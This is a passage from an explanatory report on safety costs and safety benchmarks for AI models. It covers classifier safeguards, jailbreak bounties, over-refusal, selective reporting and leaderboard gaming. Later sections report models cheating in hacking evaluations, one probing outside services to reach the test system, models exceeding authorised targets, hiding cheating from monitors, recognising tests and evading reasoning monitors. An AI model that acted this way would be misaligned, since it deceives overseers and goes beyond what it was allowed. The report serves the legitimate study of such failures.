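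That last gain comes partly from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1 point and a reply containing safety education 2. A model could gain a point on malicious requests by adding a paragraph of advice to every refusal. The human evaluation is better evidence. Reviewers compared replies to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy or the scale. They found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the other version more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other's.

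Safe-completions do well in a table that scores both safety and helpfulness on sensitive requests, but they could do badly in one that counts only refusals, because general advice in reply to a harmful request doesn't count as a refusal, even if it is safe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on safe replies that offer explanations and alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

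### Classifiers that became cheaper to run

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add classifiers, separate systems that block dangerous requests and replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the user's request, and another scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop the reply partway through.

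Sharma and colleagues' prototype safeguard prioritised safety. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody found one that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, a rate the researchers call impractical.

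The researchers then retrained the classifiers on a smaller model with more examples of harmless content. The new version blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts involving chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. With the prototype's broader rules, refusals were about 1.74%, so the lower figure is partly due to the new version guarding against fewer dangers.

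The 0.38 points amount to only 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, and Anthropic reported that the increase wasn't statistically significant. The system's thresholds are more revealing. Sharma and colleagues set them to block as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms below fixed limits, such as an extra 0.5% on one set of ordinary conversations. This maximises safety under a limit on lost usefulness, whereas safe reinforcement learning usually maximises performance under a limit on harm.

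In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce these costs, which they say had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. They also needed to stop attackers from disguising a reply so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. Their new "exchange" classifier, which reads the request and reply together, found more attacks but cost 50% more to run. They therefore added a cheap first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier.

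If the second-stage check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first version of the first-stage check uses about a third of a unit and sends 10% of traffic to the second stage, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The final system replaces the first-stage check with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its reply. The probe uses almost no extra compute and sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth as much. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

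Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. The older system here is their own implementation of the 2025 design:

| System | Cost of safeguards (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
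| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model and that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% in the table. This is the fairer figure because the 0.38% came from a different test of a different system.

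The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two versions before it, about 14 more requests per 100,000 than the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues accepted this in exchange for much less computation and, apparently, better protection. Protection is the system's purpose, but the evidence that it improved is thin, and far weaker than the evidence for the drop in computation. If the final system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, attackers would find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The test questions and the rewards for attackers also changed between rounds, which makes the results harder to compare.

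### Safety training for reasoning models

The largest published safety taxes come from research on reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason, and trained it for five passes on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. The refusals followed a short, fixed line of thought in one version, called DirectRefusal, and long reasoning in the other, which used examples from the SafeChain dataset.

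| Stage of training | Average accuracy on three tests | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe by this measure but erased all its gains from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 0.24 points for each point of harm removed, compared with 0.52 for DirectRefusal, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions. A reader who wants the smallest loss of accuracy would choose SafeChain, while one who accepts at most 5% harmful answers would have to choose DirectRefusal.

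Huang and colleagues measured SafeChain's tax less precisely than the average suggests. One of the three tests, the AIME mathematics contest, has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average. With SafeChain, the model's score on that test fell from 40% to 30%, and those three problems account for almost half of the average loss. The loss from DirectRefusal is too large to explain this way, but much of it may come from teaching the model to think briefly. Training the same model on 1,000 harmless questions with equally brief reasoning would help separate that effect from the effect of learning to refuse.

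The harm score has problems too. One of the "harmful" questions that Huang and colleagues print is a request for a Spanish swear word, which a language student might reasonably want to know. Some of the apparent safety gain may therefore come from over-refusal, which neither of their two main measures would detect.

Huang and colleagues' results for other models are mixed. On DeepSeek32B, SafeChain reduced accuracy on the GPQA science questions by only 1 point and lowered harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. They suggest that accuracy fell so little because the SafeChain examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled DeepSeek32B's own reasoning. On LIMO32B, SafeChain reduced accuracy by 8 points, and harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

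Later researchers have tried to reduce the loss, some by using the idea that familiar examples do less damage. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusing, has it write its own safety examples, and then trains it on them. The paper reports favourable trade-offs between safety and reasoning on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes another approach, which keeps the parameters most important for reasoning fixed during safety training. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety examples can improve the trade-off, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain DirectRefusal's poor result. The 2025 survey concludes that such fixes reduce the tax but leave a slight loss.

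Other evidence suggests that reasoning and safety are compatible. *SafeChain* reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, though Huang and colleagues dispute this. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. This comparison shows that a developer can build a model that reasons and resists attacks, but it doesn't measure the tax, because we don't know how well those models would have reasoned without safety training.

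### Safety work without a column

A table can also make a worthwhile protection look like a pure loss. Suppose a model causes a disaster once in every 100,000 requests, and a protection cuts this to once in a million but lowers the model's accuracy by 2 points. In a test of 1,000 requests, the unprotected model has a 99% chance of causing no disaster. Both versions would probably get a perfect safety score, and the unprotected one would Pareto-dominate the other because it is more accurate. A tester would need about 3 million requests without a disaster to be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below one in a million.

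Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack their classifiers because searching for failures works better than waiting for them. But their final safety figure is based on a single serious vulnerability, and people with more skill or time may find others. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although nobody in the programme had found one that extracted answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

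Joint reporting can also undervalue methods whose benefits appear only in stronger models. If Askell and colleagues had tested their prompt only on small models, they would have found that it harmed coding and might have dropped it. The prompt also reduced toxic replies to toxic requests more in larger models. Conversely, a method that barely reduces capability in today's models could reduce it substantially in more capable ones, so current results can make a method look better or worse than it will be in later models.

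The table has no row for theory, because a proof about when people can safely supervise an AI system doesn't produce a score such as a refusal rate. Researchers still publish theory, as several of the safe reinforcement learning papers discussed earlier show. Work without a score can also become useful to people who care about scores. Anthropic says that the probes in its classifiers, which take little compute, build on its research into interpretability, an area HELM had left out because it couldn't measure it. This rewards the interpretability work that reduces compute, which may not be the work that matters most for safety.

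Methods with a large tax also get published. Huang and colleagues reported DirectRefusal's losses in full and released the data, and Sharma and colleagues described the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. But the heavy loss was a finding or a starting point in both papers, and neither recommends deploying a system with such a loss.

Joint tables plausibly discourage safety work they don't score, and the multitask model gives a reason to expect this. But these examples can't establish it, because they include only work that researchers finished and published. Better evidence would come from comparing the acceptance and deployment rates of safety methods that offer similar protection but reduce capability by different amounts.

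### The case for demanding a small tax

Anthropic's 2025 prototype safeguard would have refused nearly half of customers' requests, and no company could sell a general-purpose chatbot that did that. Reducing refusals and computing costs was therefore safety work, because it made the safeguard practical enough to protect real users. Cunningham and colleagues published the cheaper system at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, where other developers could learn from it.

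Publishing what a safeguard costs may also persuade other developers to adopt it. A company that doesn't know the cost can assume it is too high, but that is harder to argue once a competitor has reported an added cost of about 1%. This hasn't been enough to persuade every developer. Six months after Cunningham and colleagues described their system, FAR.AI could still defeat Grok 4.5's safeguards for $58. Cost may not be the main obstacle, since a developer also needs training data, skilled attackers for testing and the will to use them. Sharma and colleagues also withheld some details of their method for security reasons, which makes it harder to copy.

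If researchers expect safety methods to reduce capability only slightly, they may refuse to consider any that reduce it more. A method that lowers accuracy by 5 points may be unsuitable for a homework assistant but well worth using in a system that could help someone make a biological weapon. Requiring almost no loss would rule out the method in both cases.

### Tables, customers and governments

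It is hard to credit joint reporting with the first two lines of work, because customers notice refusals, slow replies and high prices whether or not anyone publishes them in a table. OpenAI tested safe-completions on requests from its own users, and Anthropic pays to run its classifiers on each request. The effect of joint reporting should be easier to see in university research on reasoning models, because those researchers have no customers. Huang's team, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, measured the safety tax as lost accuracy on three public benchmarks. This is consistent with the idea that standard benchmarks shape what researchers count as a loss, although researchers would have good reason to measure accuracy on hard questions anyway.

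The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 helps to separate these pressures. Anthropic deliberately made the model's classifiers strict, so that they sent requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a biologist lost most of what the new model offered. Anthropic knowingly accepted that loss so that it could sell the model for other uses. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Commercial pressure therefore favoured a very restrictive safeguard, because the alternative was not being able to sell the model in the meantime.

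How much blocked questions lowered Fable 5's results on public leaderboards depended on how testers scored them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored the model in two ways. Fable 5 got 93.18% on the GPQA Diamond science questions and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but got 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis also accepted answers from Opus 4.8, and ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index.

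Governments also influenced the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access to the model soon after its release, and restored it with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that in over 99% of cases this classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Government pressure can explain that change without any pressure from a leaderboard or dissatisfied customers.

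In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards, reducing the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The new rules allow more harmless questions, such as those about symptoms and lab results, but still block professional research that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic is more likely to have made the change for customers who wanted answers about biology than for its rankings. Fable 5 already ranked first overall on both Vals AI's index and Artificial Analysis's, so narrowing the safeguards could do little for its headline position. Anthropic did give frustrated users as a reason, but it would probably have said the same if it cared about its rankings.

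## How do developers use, ignore and game safety scores?

A safety leaderboard can influence a company only if the company cares about its ranking. For years, most public safety tests didn't have that influence. Paul Röttger and colleagues counted 102 safety datasets published since 2018, but evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024, according to Kaiyom and colleagues.

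When Kaiyom and colleagues launched HELM Safety in November 2024, they found 17 current results, 16 of which were for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Meta and Mistral had none. Newer models also tended to have fewer results than older ones from the same company. GPT-4 Turbo had three and GPT-4o had none, while Claude 3 Opus had three and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one. Customers therefore had less information about the newer models, which they were most likely to buy. Some of the results came from the tests' creators, so part of the gap may reflect the time they need to test a new model.

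### What developers publish now

In 2026, developers still reported far fewer responsible-AI results than capability results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, checked which results the developers of seven prominent models had reported on nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover matters such as bias, resistance to misuse and truthfulness. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and 5 of the 63 possible responsible-AI results. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks. The 2024 and 2026 counts cover different tests, so they can't show whether reporting has got worse.

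Stanford HAI cautions that blank entries don't prove neglect, because developers also run internal tests and hire people to attack their models. A company can publish a great deal about safety without filling in any shared table. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's technical report, includes jailbreaks, deception, hidden malicious instructions, and testing by two outside groups. At the launch, OpenAI also reported that the new model handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. But the requests came from OpenAI's users and from people it had asked to attack the model. Unless OpenAI releases them, nobody else can run the same comparison on Claude or Gemini.

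Developers also have less reason to report a test that no longer separates their models from anyone else's. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, according to Stanford HAI. MLCommons made its AILuminate benchmark harder by adding jailbreak attempts, and nearly every model's score fell, some by a full grade or more. But that version was a trial, and MLCommons identified the models only by number in the published results, so the scores did not affect any developer's reputation.

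### Five people who build safety tests

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University asked five benchmark developers what happens to a safety test after publication. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the developers worked in industry at the time and one at a university, and their tests covered subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health.

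The participants who built benchmarks hoped that their tests would guide progress, let people compare models and hold companies to account, but they were unsure whether anyone used them. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but didn't know if any model developer had adopted it. The industry participants didn't use published benchmarks in their safety evaluations. They relied on internal tests that they kept changing in response to user logs, complaints and deliberate attacks.

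Only one of the five had updated a benchmark after publishing it. The others had no plans to, mainly because it takes time and money and brings little reward. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive when he couldn't tell whether anyone was using it. Companies, in turn, have less reason to adopt a test that nobody maintains, which can further weaken the incentive to maintain it.

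One participant thought that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Ren and colleagues suggested a similar motive for safetywashing. Another participant worried that a good score could give developers a false sense of safety.

Five interviews can show that these experiences occur, but not how common they are. Even if the sample were random and one of the five people held a view, the share of all benchmark developers who hold it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited mainly through their own professional networks and social media. The finding about internal tests has somewhat more support, since Li, Tang and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which benchmark users also described turning to internal tests.

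If most companies do rely on internal tests, joint reporting probably affects their safety work less than people hope or fear, because a public score that a safety team ignores can't encourage good work or distort it. University researchers are more exposed to these incentives because they often need results on a public benchmark to publish a new method.

### Choosing which result to show

A developer can get a good public safety score without making its model any safer, most simply by running many tests and publishing only the favourable results. The blank cells in Stanford's table could be results that developers withheld or tests they never ran. To prove selective reporting, someone would have to find the results a company left out.

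A company's choice of test conditions is easier to document. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. The benchmark's creator, the Arc Prize Foundation, confirmed that score with a powerful set of software tools, but found that Astra scored 63% with the benchmark's standard tools, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Both figures are correct, and 63% was still the best score of any public model, but a reader who saw only the higher figure would overestimate the model's performance under standard conditions.

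Forlini also compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page from September 3, 2026 with the page a day later. OpenAI had published the page, withdrawn it and put it back with different numbers:

| Score | First version | After the page returned | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
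| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes things up, is the closest of these to a safety score. The change made Astra look 4.7 times as reliable as Sol instead of 2.9 times, although the gap between them shrank from 8 points to 7.4.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers found that the system card didn't give the number of questions, so readers can't judge whether noise explains the hallucination figures. If each of Astra's two rates came from a separate sample of 200 questions, a 2.2-point difference would arise by chance about one time in five, but with 5,000 questions each it would almost never arise by chance.

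Some changes also favoured OpenAI's rivals. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's score on a healthcare test rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. The episode therefore gives reason to suspect, but does not prove, that OpenAI selected numbers to flatter its model.

According to a disclaimer on the page, scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is how much reasoning the model does before it answers. In a joint table, the safety and capability scores can therefore come from different effort levels. Suppose a model gets 90% on an exam and refuses 80% of harmful requests at high effort, but gets 75% and refuses 95% at low effort. A table of maximums would show 90% and 95%, but no customer can get both at one effort level.

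### Training on public test questions

Developers can also raise a score by training on the test, deliberately or by accident. One of the Carnegie Mellon participants said that a test prompt is valid only until its author shares it with someone, because it will soon end up in models' training data. He now estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes.

The best evidence of gaming comes from capability tests. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school maths questions. Models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The leading models, however, showed little sign of having memorised the old problems.

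OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-6 Astra. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, but the models might have seen the flaws in training (contamination), so OpenAI built a second version from flaws found in the previous three months. Forlini reports that Sol scored 5.5% or 11.5%, depending on how much reasoning it did, on what appears to be the same internal test. Contamination might explain the drop from 78.5%, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, or the scoring may be stricter. Contamination would make a model look more dangerous on this test, so a developer has a commercial motive to allow it only if customers want hacking skill.

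Contamination makes a model look safer on tests of refusal. Developers are also more tempted to train on these tests, because teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is legitimate safety work and the public test sets are full of such requests. HELM Safety includes 38,961 published attacks that any developer can download, though their availability isn't evidence that anyone has used them to cheat. Researchers could check by copying Zhang's method, writing new requests that match the old ones in subject and severity, and seeing whether models refuse them as often.

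A new safety test can raise the same question even if it is private. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This may well be a real improvement, but how far it extends to other situations depends on how closely the test resembled Astra's training. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added notes to the system card about which alignment tests it had built after training and how a test of this kind related to that training. It also warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

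### Submitting many versions

If a leaderboard lets developers test models privately, they can submit several and publish the best. The documented case is Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of anonymous replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Arena's operators disputed parts of the study.

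Meta also denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by publishing results from a version other than the one it released. But Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Outsiders are unlikely to get much stronger proof of gaming than this, and it concerns capability and popularity rather than safety.

The same trick would work on a safety score. Suppose 5% of attacks on a model succeed, and a leaderboard tests each entry with 200 attacks. If the developer submits ten equally safe versions, some will score better than others by luck. The best of the ten will have a failure rate of about 2.8% on average, so the developer can nearly halve its published failure rate without making the model any safer. Retesting that version with new attacks would bring the expected rate back to 5%.

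### Pleasing an automatic grader

Many benchmarks use a language model to grade the replies, and a developer who knows which model it is can train against it. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues tested a program that gave every question the same reply, which was written to confuse the grader. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, the program had a win rate of 86.5% after an adjustment for length. The experiment shows that a grader can be fooled, but not that any company has done it. AlpacaEval is also closer to a capability test than a safety test, because it rewards useful replies.

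Four of the five tests in HELM Safety also use language-model graders. Three of those four consist only of harmful or adversarial prompts, so a program that refused everything should earn nearly full marks on them without any clever text. It would lose marks on the fourth, XSTest, which includes harmless requests. More subtly, a developer could train a model until the grader scores its borderline replies highly. People might still consider those replies harmful, particularly as Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scoring methods can give the same replies widely different scores.

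### When the model cheats

Like developers, AI agents can now distort a test, because they can search the internet, run code and look for weaknesses in the software that tests them. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, reported on this in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In AISI's tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. AISI counts an attempt as cheating if the model breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal, for example by looking up the solution or attacking the testing software.

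All five models tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs are independent, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be noise. Repeated runs of the same task aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks the details of training matter more than capability. Gray Swan's later tests of cheating on ordinary tasks also found large differences between models.

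In one case, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible. The model was so persistent that it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledges it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

Cheating affects both the safety and capability columns of a joint table. A model that finds the answer by cheating gets credit for a skill it may not have, so the unsafe act raises its capability score. Suppose one model solves 60% of tasks honestly, while a second solves 56% honestly and 6% by cheating. A table of success rates ranks the second model higher, at 62%. AISI reads the records by hand before it publishes capability results and believes that no undetected cheating has affected them. Reading the records can't correct every evaluation. Cheating significantly affected an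 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another independent evaluator.

The cheating rate is a safety score, and a model can lower it by hiding its cheating better. AISI used another language model to search the records for violations and warns that this monitor may have missed some, so the rates are lower bounds. If one model cheats in 10% of runs and the monitor catches 90% of those, its measured rate is 9%. If a second model cheats in 14% of runs but the monitor catches only half of those, its measured rate is 7%, and it ranks as safer.

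Asking the models doesn't solve this, because they didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. AISI doesn't take this as proof of deceit, since a model may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. Whatever the reason for a violation, it isn't counted in a ranking if the monitor misses it.

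### When the model recognises a test

A model might also behave well because it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that the model often recognised tests (Fortune, 2025). According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

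To see what this could do to a ranking, suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at its normal rate *m* the rest of the time. If it recognises a share *q* of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

(1 − *q*) × *m*.

A model that misbehaves 4% of the time and never recognises a test scores 4%. A model that misbehaves 10% of the time, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well on those, scores 2%. The second model appears twice as safe, but it misbehaves two and a half times as often in real use. A developer's score could also improve from one release to the next only because the newer model is better at recognising tests.

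The example is a worst case. A model can notice a test and behave as it would have anyway, or it can behave worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. More signs of awareness may also mean only that a model writes down its suspicions more often. But a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and Mowshowitz points out that GPT-6 Astra already did so.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores probably mean things are getting worse, because the tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. His worry is reasonable, but the scores can't show whether he is right. OpenAI would need to know how the two models behave when neither suspects a test, and recordings of real use are probably the best available evidence of that.

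A model's ability to recognize tests is harder to fix than the problems that developers cause. Keeping questions private stops a company from training on them, but a model can still detect that a scenario looks artificial. This affects some scores more than others. A model should refuse a request for a bomb recipe whether or not the request is a test, and a developer can train it to do so. A test of whether an agent will sabotage its work when nobody is watching depends much more on the agent believing it is unobserved.

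### Do poor scores change models?

At least one developer has recently updated a model after a poor safety score. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, three weeks before its release. One of its tests asks an agent to get dangerous orders past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them at the same stage. SecureBio told OpenAI on October 30 and received updated versions of the model on November 6. With the classifiers still off, the updated model refused every request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

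The versions with full production safeguards had refused all the requests throughout, so ordinary users probably could never have gotten this help. The fix still matters, because an attacker might get past the classifiers and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. But the retest used the same benchmark that had revealed the fault, so a score of 100% is weaker evidence about similar requests than it would have been if OpenAI hadn't known what the test contained.

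Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also changed how readily GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol refuse high-risk requests, after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak. In both cases, a poor score led to a change before the model's public release. Neither score was on a leaderboard at the time, and SecureBio published its results only on December 2. OpenAI may have expected publication and wanted to avoid embarrassment, but it had ample reason to fix a biological safeguard anyway.

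These cases suggest that a score is most likely to change a model when the developer receives it before launch and it identifies a specific fault. Public leaderboards usually test models after release, when changes are more disruptive, and a single averaged score doesn't show the developer what to fix. A low rank could still influence the next model. Researchers could test this by giving developers detailed results on two sets of safety tests, publishing the scores for only one set, and checking whether the next models improve more on that set.

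## Which reporting standards have been proposed, and what would they change?

Researchers, standards bodies and governments have proposed fixes for nearly every problem in how people report safety alongside capability. Many of the fixes take little extra work, because testers already have the necessary numbers or can calculate them from finished runs. Almost all are voluntary, so developers and leaderboard operators who ignore them usually lose nothing.

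### Separating safety from capability

Ren and colleagues want everyone who publishes a new safety test to report its capabilities correlation. They review the usual arguments for and against treating topics such as alignment as separate from capability, find them a poor guide, and recommend measuring the overlap instead. A creator testing 26 models on 500 questions would have to collect 13,000 replies. This is a small expense for a chatbot test but a large one if each question takes an agent hours.

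Training compute can serve as a rough substitute for the capability score. Ren and colleagues estimate it as six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. The substitute worked well on two tests of human preference. MT-Bench correlated 79% with capability and 80% with compute, and Chatbot Arena correlated about 62% with both. But developers don't always publish the necessary figures, and the team had estimates for only 21 of its 26 chat models.

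The capabilities correlation would be useful as a label but a bad entry requirement. A benchmark creator would need roughly 200 independent models to estimate a correlation of 50% to within 10 points, far more than are usually tested. A creator could also lower the correlation by making the test less reliable. If random noise with *k* times the variance of the original scores is added, an ordinary correlation of *r* falls to *r*/√(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3, a correlation of 80% drops to 40%, the edge of what Ren and colleagues count as low, although only the test's reliability has changed. Running the test twice would reveal the problem, because the two sets of scores would have a correlation of only 25% with each other. Reviewers who ask for the capabilities correlation should therefore also ask for the correlation between repeated runs.

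A test can also control for capability directly. The simplest way is to apply a safety method to one model and compare the versions before and after. Across different models, a statistician can fit a line that predicts safety from capability and report how far each model is above or below it. Suppose the line is

predicted safety = 20 + 0.8 × capability.

A model that scores 90 for capability and 90 for safety is 2 points below the safety score predicted from its capability, while one that scores 60 and 75 is 7 points above. A developer who raises capability from 60 to 90 has to raise safety by more than 24 points to improve the adjusted score. That suits a research prize, but a hospital choosing a chatbot still needs the raw safety score. The adjusted score also changes whenever new models shift the fitted line used for the predictions.

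For robots, Jiang recommends reporting safety cost separately for successful and failed runs. This takes no new experiments, and it would have made the fault in VLA-Arena's scoring code obvious, since failed runs had almost no safety cost. The split can mislead if one robot succeeds only on easy tasks, because its successes would look safer than those of a robot that also completes the dangerous ones. The table should therefore also break the results down by task.

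Neither proposal has become a general rule. Wang and colleagues calculated capabilities correlations for four agent-safety benchmarks that other people had created. Conference reviewers could ask benchmark creators to calculate these correlations themselves, and a leaderboard's host could split costs by outcome without anyone's permission.

### Making scores checkable

Jiang proposes publishing every score with an evaluator version card that records the version of the scoring code, the simulator version, the procedure for setting up each run, and the random seeds. Filling one in takes minutes. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) ask for the equivalent information in language-model tests, including the exact model, the date of access, the system prompt, and the version and instructions of any model that grades the replies. Readers could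 use the cards to identify which scores a newly discovered fault affects, though the cards wouldn't correct those scores. For VLA-Arena, Jiang had to infer which scores were affected from arithmetic patterns in the published numbers.

To correct old scores, a robot benchmark would need to log what happened in each run and which safety violations the code detected, so that the host could apply new rules without running the robot again. Storing the logs costs money, and replaying them can be difficult. Jiang accepted a replay only if it matched the original run exactly, and replays on a different type of processor did not match.

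Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that evaluators need transcripts to check agent safety. It describes using a separate language model to search transcripts of customer-service agents for broken rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the agents' success rates could not have revealed. But publishing a transcript also reveals the test question and sometimes a dangerous answer, so a leaderboard with private questions would have to restrict access to trusted auditors.

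The third safeguard is to run a policy that does nothing, such as Jiang's motionless robot, whenever the scoring code changes. Checking only the final score wouldn't be enough, because VLA-Arena's released code penalised falls only after a success, so a robot that never moved would have had a total fall penalty of zero. Jiang found the fault by checking, before the end of the run, whether the code reported each object as fallen.

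Testing with a policy that does nothing can't reveal harm that the code misses. VLA-Arena's newer code passes this test because it measures only how far an object has tilted, but the software still contains the wrong starting positions. A good set of automatic checks would therefore include a robot that deliberately knocks things over. It could also include expert demonstrations, which a VLA-Arena contributor has suggested using to measure false alarms.

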